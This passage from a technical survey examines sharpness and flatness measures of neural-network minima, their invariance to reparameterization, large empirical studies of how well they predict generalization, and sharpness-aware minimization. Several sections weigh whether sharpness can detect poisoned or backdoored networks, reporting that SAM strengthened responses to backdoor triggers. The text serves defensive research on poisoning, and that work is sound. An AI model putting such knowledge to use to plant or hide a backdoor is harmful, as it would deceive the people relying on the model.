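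This is a fair defense of experiments in which the same people train all the networks with similar settings, but it helps little with somebody else's network, whose weights may have changed scale after training. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, simulated this by training small image classifiers and then rescaling their layers by random factors between 5 and 25. After the rescaling, plain Hessian measures correlated only very weakly with generalization error.

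Another reply is to combine sharpness with the size of the weights, as the PAC-Bayes bound does. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is more robust than sharpness alone. The two-weight network is an exception. The squared length of its weights is also w₁² + w₂², so rescaling moves both quantities in the same direction. A bound that adds them penalizes the unbalanced version twice, even though it computes the same function.

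### Measures that rescaling doesn't change

The more thorough reply is to build measures that have the same value for equivalent networks. In the table below, H is the Hessian at a minimum, w_l denotes the weights of layer l, and H_l is the block of H for those weights. The last column applies to every solution of the two-weight network.

| Measure | Formula | Unaffected by | Two-weight network |
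|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max(H) | Rotations of the weights that preserve the function | 2 or more |
| Adaptive sharpness | Largest L(w + d) − L(w) with Σ dᵢ²/wᵢ² ≤ ρ² | Positive rescaling of layers or single units | About ρ² |
| Relative flatness | ‖w_l‖² · trace(H_l) | Positive rescaling of whole layers | 1 per layer |
| Filter-normalized curvature | dᵀHd, for a random d scaled filter by filter | Positive rescaling of whole layers | 2 on average |
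| Fisher-based sharpness | λ_max(F⁻¹H) | Any smooth change of coordinates | 1 |

Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its size. If a weight becomes ten times larger and the weights after it ten times smaller, a move in that weight must be ten times as long to change the loss by the same amount. The measure allows moves ten times as long, so its value stays the same. This also holds when a single hidden unit's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor.

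Relative flatness multiplies each layer's Hessian block by the squared length of that layer's weights. When the weights grow by a factor of λ, the block shrinks by a factor of λ² and the squared length grows by the same factor, so the product doesn't change. Petzka and colleagues point out that rescaling a single unit can still change this product, so for that case they use w_jᵀH_jw_j, where w_j holds the incoming weights of unit j and H_j is their block of the Hessian. They sum the layers' values or take the largest to get one number for a network, because a low value in one layer can't by itself explain good performance.

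Filter normalization is mainly a method for plotting loss surfaces. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit or channel. The method takes a random direction and rescales the part for each filter to match that filter's length. This cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers, but it doesn't fully cancel the effect of rescaling single units, because a unit's outgoing weights belong to many different filters in the next layer and each filter has only one length.

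The Fisher information matrix F measures how fast the network's output probabilities change as its weights change. For a small weight change d, the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after is about ½dᵀFd. At a minimum of the loss, a change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns the Hessian H into JᵀHJ and F into JᵀFJ, so the eigenvalues of F⁻¹H stay the same. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses the Fisher matrix to define an invariant measure, but notes that the estimate computed in practice is not exactly invariant.

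F also can't be inverted along directions that leave the outputs unchanged. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* handles this by using ordinary distance between weights to separate these redundant directions from the rest.

A measure with this much invariance can fail to distinguish networks that generalize from networks that don't. If a network fits its training data exactly under half the squared error, and we treat its outputs as the means of normal distributions with variance 1, then H and F are the same matrix on the training inputs. Outside the redundant directions, every eigenvalue of F⁻¹H is 1, whether or not the network generalizes. Measuring farther from the minimum doesn't help, because the training loss after any change to the parameters equals the KL divergence that the change causes. Under this loss, the measure can distinguish between such networks only if F is computed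 on different inputs than H.

### Transformers have more redundancy

In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates the words of a text to each other, each head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K that affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. Multiplying Q by A⁻¹ and K by Aᵀ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that this makes half the weights redundant in an attention layer with a single head and square matrices. In the usual design with 12 narrower heads, the same calculation gives 1 redundant weight in 24.

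Adaptive sharpness removes only a small part of this freedom. Suppose a row of Q is (1, 0), and A rotates it by 45 degrees to about (0.71, 0.71). Before the rotation, only the first weight can move, because the second is held at zero. Afterwards, both can move. Rotation doesn't affect plain sharpness, because rotating a ball gives the same ball, so this sensitivity comes from the change that adaptive sharpness makes to correct for a different kind of redundancy.

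The alternative from da Silva and colleagues, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point. It measures the length of a move (d_Q, d_K) by

trace((QᵀQ)⁻¹d_Qᵀd_Q) + trace((KᵀK)⁻¹d_Kᵀd_K),

which is the square of the length and has the same value for every choice of A. If Q and K are single numbers, this is the sum from the table, d_Q²/Q² + d_K²/K². The measure then looks for the largest rise in loss over moves of limited length, leaving out the redundant directions. The moves follow curved paths because the yardstick itself changes with the weights. Da Silva and colleagues approximate the curve to second order, and show that ignoring it in the case of simple rescaling gives back adaptive sharpness. For weights outside the attention layers they keep the adaptive rule.

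Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, give a case where the redundancy-free description is explicit. Their network squares the input to each hidden unit, so its output is Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)². The output depends on the weights only through the matrix Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, so one can measure curvature with respect to the entries of that matrix. Their general construction has to exclude networks with inactive or duplicate hidden units, where the redundancy changes form. The flat networks that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained in the 1990s, with all but one hidden unit effectively switched off, are close to these excluded cases.

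Miyagawa (2026) shows in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* that flatness of this kind can still support a guarantee. For a network that fits its data exactly under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian in the reduced space limits how much the output changes, on average, when the training inputs change slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches) is stable at such a point only if the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the step size. The theorem assumes that steps are taken in the reduced space. The bound is also loose, permitting a trace of 640 with batches of 32 and a step size of 0.1. A guarantee of low test loss also requires new inputs to fall close to the training inputs.

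### What do invariant measures still miss?

Requiring invariance doesn't settle which sharpness measure to use. Da Silva and colleagues derive two versions of geodesic sharpness for the simple model y = Σ xᵢuᵢvᵢ, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. Both versions stay the same when uᵢ grows and vᵢ shrinks to match. One is proportional to the distance between the learned products uᵢvᵢ and the least-squares solution. The other, at an exact fit, is proportional to the square of the largest product. A network could therefore be flat by one measure and sharp by the other. In their experiments the two versions mostly agreed, but sharper networks generalized better on one task and worse on another.

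Invariance also doesn't fix the earlier problem that cross-entropy flattens as a network grows more confident. Scaling up the scores changes the predicted probabilities, so it isn't a reparameterization. For two classes with score difference γ and features of length 1, relative flatness in the last layer is γ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.17 at γ = 5 and less than a millionth at γ = 20.

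There is also a gap between a measure on paper and the quantity that people compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a common shortcut for relative flatness in the last layer:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W holds one row of weights per class, h is the vector of features entering the layer and p is the vector of class probabilities. Softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of W therefore changes no prediction. It doesn't change exact relative flatness either, but it can make the shortcut as large as one likes. With a single feature and two classes whose weights are 1 and −1, ‖W‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both weights raises it to 202.

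Statisticians often make a shift of this kind by setting one class's weights to zero as a reference. Opazo proves that doing so to a centered layer doubles the shortcut on average over the choice of class. Ordinary training stays closer to the center. In five image classifiers, the shortcut began 10 to 12 percent above its centered value, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, brought it down towards that value. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity, but in small transformers trained on modular addition, the corrected shortcut was still more than 100 times the exact quantity.

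The error matters when the shortcut is part of training. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks that gave the same predictions, but the shortcut's value was 100 times larger for one network in each pair than for the other. After one training step with the shortcut in the objective, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. With the corrected version, they still matched.

Opazo also found a mistake in a published guarantee that used the shortcut to limit how much the loss on an example can rise when the input changes slightly. The guarantee left out the slope of the loss because the average training loss has zero slope at a minimum, but the slopes for individual examples can be nonzero and cancel out. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples all have the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best network gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and every example has a nonzero gradient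 there. Moving the input of a label-1 example to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, over 210 times what the curvature formula allows. When Opazo shifted the features of a test image by a thousandth of their length in trained image classifiers, the missing slope term was typically about eleven times the curvature term.

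## How well does sharpness predict test error across many networks?

No theoretical argument singles out one sharpness measure as correct, so researchers also train hundreds or thousands of networks, measure the sharpness and test error of each, and check whether the two rise together. They often do in small convolutional image classifiers. The relationship is usually weak in transformers, and in several experiments the sharper networks had lower test error.

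### Rank correlation

The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which depends only on how the networks rank by sharpness and by test error. A pair of networks agrees if the sharper one has the higher test error, and disagrees if it has the lower test error. τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if sharpness ranks the networks exactly as test error does, −1 if it reverses the order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

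| Network | Sharpness | Test error, case 1 | Test error, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| B | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| C | 40 | 6% | 9% |
| D | 80 | 9% | 8% |

Four networks make six pairs. In case 1, sharpness and test error rank every pair the same way except B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is five sixths here. τ depends only on the rankings, so it would stay the same if D's sharpness were 8,000 instead of 80.

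In case 2, suppose that A and B trained with small batches and C and D with large ones. Sharpness and test error give the same order for four of the six pairs and opposite orders for two, so τ = 0.33. The two pairs that disagree, A with B and C with D, are the only pairs with the same batch size. Sharpness therefore reflects the effect of batch size, but it wrongly orders every pair of networks with equal batch sizes.

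### Thousands of small image classifiers

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Yiding Jiang and four colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using three values for each of seven settings, or 2,187 combinations. They trained the networks until cross-entropy reached about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict much of the difference in test error. They excluded the fewer than 5% that never reached this level. Five repetitions and a further round on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Jiang and colleagues compared over 40 measures with the generalization gap, which is the test error rate minus the training error rate.

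The best sharpness measure was the inverse of the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction. Its τ was 0.484, so it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. The number of weights had a τ of −0.175. Ranking the networks by their true gap plus a random error of two percentage points would have a τ of 0.714.

A τ computed over the whole collection can mislead in the same way as case 2. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compute τ within each group of three networks that differ in only one setting, average the values for each setting, and then average across the seven settings to get Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11, and the best sharpness measure has a Ψ of 0.516.

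The table shows the averages for each setting. The "rule of thumb" column ranks networks by common beliefs about the setting instead of by sharpness. For example, smaller batches and more dropout (randomly switching off units during training) are each believed to give a smaller gap.

| Setting varied | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Rule of thumb, CIFAR-10 | Sharpness, SVHN | Sharpness, CIFAR-10, training stopped at loss 0.1 |
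|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

For batch size, dropout and depth, the setting itself predicts test error better than sharpness does. For learning rate and weight decay, the two predict it about equally well. Stopping training earlier halves the average correlation for sharpness. Without the scaling by weight size, τ drops to 0.40, and sharpness mostly ranks networks with different dropout rates in the wrong order (−0.33).

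Jiang and colleagues also found that sharpness gives a little information about the gap beyond what the settings give. They used a scale where 1 means complete information about which of two networks has the larger gap. Once two of the settings were known, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, compared with 0.0004 for random guessing and 0.050 for an oracle with an error of five percentage points.

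### Why look at the worst case?

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages of this kind can hide failures. Suppose one measure gets every pair right in 90 kinds of comparison and every pair wrong in 10 others, while a second gets 10% of pairs wrong in each of the 100 kinds. Both are right 90% of the time on average, but the first is useless to anyone who faces one of the 10 bad kinds without knowing it. They consider a theory of generalization only as strong as its weakest part, so they judge each measure by its worst result.

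They trained 1,000 configurations of a similar convolutional network, with ten random seeds each. The configurations differed in learning rate, depth, width, training set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). An "environment" is a pair of configurations that differ in exactly one of these, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3. Pairing each of the ten networks from one configuration with each of the ten from the other gives 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose test errors clearly differ. Random guessing would give a sign-error of 0.5 on average.

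Ranking two networks with nearly equal test errors is mostly guesswork, so with 10,000 test images, their rule discards pairs that differ by less than about two percentage points. Width had so little effect on test error that only 328 of the 4,000 environments for width passed this filter.

Across 1.6 million comparisons, every one of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it put all the pairs in the wrong order. Results differed a lot by setting:

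- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, though some based on the size of the weights went wrong for shallow, narrow networks.
- For changes in depth, many measures failed in most environments. A flatness measure based on random noise scaled to the weights did well between depths 3 and 4 and failed completely between 4 and 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
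- For changes in learning rate, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others.

These results don't directly overturn the earlier ones. Six of the 24 measures are based on flatness, but all six use random noise, and the worst-case measure that did best in the earlier study is missing. Most of the earlier networks also used dropout, which these networks didn't. When Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the gap, many measures predicted it better than a constant guess even in their worst configuration, and some of the PAC-Bayes measures were among the best.

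The worst-case standard is strict, since a measure fails if it does badly in a single environment. But it suits a security test, because an attacker can choose the environment.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Both studies used small convolutional networks trained from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers and to models that start from pretrained weights. They correlated test error with adaptive sharpness, which doesn't change when the layers are rescaled. They computed it on the raw class scores and again on scores divided by their standard deviation, which prevents a network from looking flatter just because it is more confident.

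The table gives the range of τ over these two versions and several radii. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, BERT is an early language model, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The two CIFAR-10 groups include only networks with at most 1% training error.

| Networks | Number trained | τ, worst-case sharpness | τ, average-case sharpness |
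|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet from scratch | 56 | −0.42 to 0.09 | −0.55 to 0.46 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 54 | −0.49 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.02 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | −0.08 to 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | −0.11 to 0.05 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 200 | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.53 to 0.18 |
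| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.46 to −0.10 |

Sharpness did best in the first row, where average-case sharpness on normalized scores had a τ of 0.42 to 0.46 at all three radii. But the same measure had a τ of −0.11 to −0.25 for the transformers pretrained on the larger collection, so anyone who had adopted it after the first experiment would have ranked those transformers slightly worse than chance.

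Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough to rule out a poisoned minimum when a network is very flat. They found no consistent support for either hypothesis, even among the CIFAR-10 networks, which resemble those in the earlier studies.

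Sharpness did track the learning rate in both CIFAR-10 groups. Networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, most clearly among those with the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Higher learning rates also tend to lower test error for the ResNets, so among ResNets with the same augmentation, the flatter ones had lower test error. Most of this pattern disappeared when ResNets with different augmentation were pooled, leaving a τ of 0.30 or −0.36 depending on whether the scores were normalized. For the vision transformers, sharpness tracked the learning rate just as well, but its correlation with test error was negative.

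A high learning rate made the CLIP models flatter but hurt their performance, because it moved them further from the pretrained features, which work well on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the τ between sharpness and error was as low as −0.67. The sharper models did better there because they had changed less in fine-tuning.

The BERT models are the closest of these to the problem of backdoors, because they performed alike on ordinary test data but very differently on other inputs. The comparison is only an analogy, since nobody had tampered with them. The 50 models differed only in their random seed and scored almost the same on MNLI. But on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer, their accuracy in one category ranged from 5% to 55%. Worst-case sharpness barely distinguished them,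 with a τ between −0.24 and −0.07 over three categories of HANS. With average-case sharpness, τ reached −0.58 in the category with the widest spread, so the sharper models took the shortcut less often.

The simple model Σ xᵢuᵢvᵢ, which da Silva and colleagues also used, shows why no single measure can work everywhere. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the products uᵢvᵢ, and the worst-case version equals the largest of them. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is a good sign if all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. The average-case measure reached a τ of about 0.8, and the two measures could rank the models in opposite orders. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the true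 relation between inputs and outputs, which is hard for photographs or text.

### Comparisons since 2025

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that some tasks need a complex function. In a small two-class problem, they moved the classes closer together so that the boundary between them had to be more exact. The minima became sharper, but the networks still classified new points perfectly. This complicates the argument that sharp minima come from boundaries that lie too close to the training points, since the correct boundary sometimes runs close to them.

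They then trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with training that added weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization, using matched random seeds. The networks trained with these additions were often sharper, by measures that layer rescaling doesn't change, while also having higher test accuracy, confidence that more closely matched how often they were right, and better handling of corrupted images.

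The relationship between flatness and generalization also depended on how the networks were trained. Across 240 ResNet-18 minima on CIFAR-10, flatter networks had clearly smaller generalization gaps when trained without any additions, but not when trained with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

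Complexity is one interpretation of this result, but lower confidence may explain part of it. Augmentation and weight decay keep a network from becoming extremely confident on its training data, and cross-entropy has more curvature when confidence is lower. A regularized network could therefore look sharper even if its decision boundary were no more complex.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) also found that how well sharpness predicts generalization depends on what varies between the networks. Training ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, with batches of 8,192 instead of 32 raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 94 to 613 and the gap between test and training cross-entropy from 0.229 to 0.399. This agrees with the large-batch experiments of 2016. But among 20 networks with the same batch size and different seeds, sharpness and the gap were uncorrelated. A sample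 of 20 is enough to detect a correlation of 0.6 four times out of five, so a weaker one could have been missed. Sharpness didn't track the gap across optimizers either.

How well sharpness predicts generalization can also depend on how training is divided among workers. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a τ of about 0.8 between one common sharpness measure and the generalization gap when a single worker does the training. When several workers train partly separately, τ for the same measure is only 0.25 with data augmentation and 0.47 without it.

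Newer measures might do better. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a "soft rank" of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably. They show that it estimates the generalization gap well if the network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold, and reasonably well if the network isn't too overconfident. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that another measure correlates strongly with generalization. Relying on either measure for unfamiliar networks would be premature before it has undergone a worst-case test like that of Dziugaite and colleagues.

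There is much less evidence about language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had barely discussed the correlation for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. Kalra and colleagues tracked curvature in OLMo-2 language models of up to 7 billion parameters to follow training and choose data mixtures. They did not use it to rank finished models. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in pretraining, where noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds regions with lower loss. If so, the flattest language model may not be the one that predicts text best.

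### Poisoning is a different intervention

All these correlations come from networks that differ in batch size, learning rate, depth or random seed. Poisoning instead changes the training data or the loss, and the comparisons don't show whether sharpness responds to that change as it does to a larger batch. Jiang and colleagues advise against testing measures on networks trained with different shares of random labels, because conclusions from such an artificial collection may not hold for ordinary networks. The same caution should apply to extending conclusions from ordinary networks to poisoned ones.

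Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to illustrate how a correlation can break under a new intervention. This linear classifier is trained to have the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, and the size of those weights gives a valid bound on the error. But doubling the weights after training worsens the bound without changing any prediction. The size of the weights was informative only because the training procedure had set it.

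Rank correlation also doesn't measure how well sharpness detects poisoned networks. With a τ of 0.484, sharpness picks the network with the larger gap in 74% of pairs, but a defender often has only one network and must compare its sharpness with a cutoff. Also, τ hardly depends on poisoned networks if they are rare. If 10 of 1,000 networks are poisoned, only 2% of all pairs include a poisoned network. Even if sharpness went from ordering all of those pairs correctly to ordering them all wrongly, τ would fall by just 0.04. A measure could therefore do well in every comparison above and miss all ten poisoned networks, or catch all ten despite a τ near zero among the clean networks.

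## What does sharpness-aware training do, on clean data and on poisoned data?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low under any small change to the weights. On photographs, it usually improves test accuracy somewhat. SAM flattens the training loss even when some of the training data is poisoned, and the result depends on the kind of poison. Networks trained with SAM memorize random wrong labels more slowly, but in experiments on backdoored training sets, SAM strengthened the network's response to the trigger.

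### The algorithm

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss L(w) with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Training then aims for

min over w of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + d) ].

The quantity in brackets is L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness defined earlier. Foret and colleagues chose it because they could prove that, with high probability, the expected test loss is at most this quantity plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

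Finding the true maximum at every step would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it with a single move uphill. Each update uses one batch of examples:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is exactly ρ away.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from step 3.

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computation. The exact gradient of the approximate objective has a further term because the uphill point depends on w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and in an initial experiment, including it made the results worse.

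### A valley with one weight

Take a single weight w with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature and λw is the gradient. Let the learning rate be 0.1, ρ be 0.05, and the starting value of w be 0.1.

With λ = 10, the gradient at the starting weight of 0.1 is 1, and plain gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, since 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0. SAM first moves uphill to 0.15, where the gradient is 1.5, so the update takes the weight to 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. From there the uphill point is −0.1, where the gradient is −1, so the next update takes the weight to 0.05. The weight then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever.

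In the flat valley (λ = 1), the weight shrinks gradually and then bounces between about 0.0026 and −0.0026, a much smaller range than in the sharp valley. The loss stays at 0.0125 in the sharp valley and about 0.0000035 in the flat one. Plain gradient descent would bring both losses to zero.

In *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Bartlett, Long and Bousquet prove this for quadratic losses with any number of weights and a single steepest direction. From almost any random start, SAM ends up bouncing from one side of the minimum to the other along that direction, at a distance of ηρλ/(2 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the largest eigenvalue. The theorem requires η to be below 1/(2λ), which rules out the case λ = 10, but the formula also holds there. The minimum is still the best point by SAM's stated objective, but SAM keeps bouncing because its uphill move has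 length ρ however small the gradient becomes.

In a real network the curvature also changes along the valley. If it depends on another weight u, the loss is ½λ(u)w² and the slope along u is ½λ′(u)w², where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with u. Under plain gradient descent w goes to zero, so the slope disappears and u stops moving, even if the curvature there is still high. SAM computes the slope at the uphill point, where w is about ρ farther from zero, so the slope never disappears and u keeps drifting toward lower curvature. Bartlett and colleagues show that near a smooth minimum this drift amounts to gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, with a smaller step size.

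Part of this flattening can leave the network's behavior unchanged. In the two-weight network with w₁w₂ = 1, SAM shrinks the difference between w₁² and w₂², which plain gradient descent with very small steps keeps constant. SAM therefore moves the weights from an unbalanced solution like (10, 0.1) toward (1, 1), which computes the same function.

### Results on clean data

The 2020 experiments covered image classifiers that other researchers had already tuned heavily. The table shows test error. AutoAugment alters the training images, and ShakeDrop adds noise to the network during training.

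| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet with AutoAugment, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet with AutoAugment, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment and ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM's extra computation doesn't explain these gains. On CIFAR, SAM still did better when Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs make twice as many passes over the data. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had an error of 18.5% after 200 passes with SAM and 20.9% after 400 without it. SAM also lowered the curvature. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ended at about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

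SAM's gains on small image benchmarks have held up but are modest. In *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024) report that SAM raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 95.2% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.1% to 79.2% on CIFAR-100.

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), Singh, Mobahi and colleagues trained transformer language models on web text. SAM usually did worse on held-out text than AdamW, the standard optimizer for such models, despite using twice the computation per step.

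Their explanation splits the gradient into two factors: the output error, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and the output derivatives, which measure how the network's scores change as each weight changes. SAM can reduce sharpness through either factor. It can do so through the output error just by making the network more confident, whether its predictions are right or wrong, because cross-entropy has little curvature at high confidence. In vision transformers the two factors contributed about equally for most of training, but in language models nearly all of the effect came through the output error. The two factors also tended to work against each other.

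Singh and colleagues therefore built Functional-SAM, which uses the output derivatives at the uphill point but the output error at the original weights. It needs as much computation as SAM. It consistently beat AdamW on held-out text when the uphill move was rescaled for each weight, as AdamW rescales its steps. The largest model tested had more than a billion parameters. Functional-SAM and AdamW took the same number of steps, so AdamW used only about half as much computation.

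### Is flatness the reason it works?

The original explanation for SAM's gains was that it finds flatter minima, and flatter minima generalize better. But SAM works best when it computes a separate uphill move for each small group of examples. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) note in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that a single move for a whole batch doesn't help unless the batch is small. If the flatness of the overall training loss explained the gains, larger groups should work at least as well. To address this, Foret and colleagues measure sharpness over small groups too, and find that this version predicts the generalization gap better.

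Researchers also disagree about whether SAM finds flatter minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues often found sharper minima after SAM, using measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. Foret and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which rescaling can change, so some of its drop from 24 to 1.0 may come from better-balanced layers.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tested the explanation on a task simple enough for exact answers. Each of the 100 training inputs is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and "flattest" means having the lowest trace among networks that fit the training data exactly. SAM computed its uphill move separately for each example.

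| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. When the units have biases, one of the flattest solutions memorizes the training data. Each of its hidden units responds to a single training example, and the output is zero for every other input. This solution is wrong on all but 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Another of the flattest solutions uses four hidden units, one for each combination of signs in the input's first two numbers, and is right on every input.

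The two solutions have the same trace. Under squared error, the trace at an exact fit is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. With 30 inputs and biases, it can't be lower than 4√31, or about 22.3, and both solutions reach this bound. So we couldn't tell which solution had learned the rule from the trace on the training data, even if we measured it perfectly.

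In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did far worse on new inputs, and its test performance began to fall after 4,000 passes. With simplified layer normalization, which divides the hidden units' outputs by their combined length, memorizing solutions are again among the flattest, but SAM found one that generalized almost perfectly. The result was the same when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights and biases so that SAM couldn't lower the sharpness just by enlarging them. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the better solution, but they don't identify it.

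### Training on wrong labels

On a poisoned training set, SAM lowers the highest training loss near the current weights, where that loss includes the poisoned examples. The algorithm treats clean and poisoned examples alike, so its uphill step follows the gradient of the loss on both together.

Most of the evidence on corrupted training data comes from random wrong labels. These aren't meant to do harm, but like availability poisoning they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The table compares accuracy on correctly labeled test images and includes *ASAM* (2021), which introduced a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness.

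| Experiment | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues, ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% |
| *ASAM*, ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| Baek and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 52.5% | 69.5% |
| Luong and colleagues, ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 59.7% | 62.5% |

SAM's lead is 42 points in the first row and 4 in the second, for the same kind of network and the same share of wrong labels. The most likely reason is that accuracy was measured at different points in training. Networks learn the correctly labeled examples first and memorize the wrong labels later, so test accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls. *ASAM* reports maximum accuracy, which leaves out the later fall. Baek and colleagues also report the peak and still find a lead of 17 points, but they trained without altered copies of the images, and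 their network performed poorly without SAM. With a standard training recipe and a well-chosen stopping point, SAM's advantage seems to be a few points.

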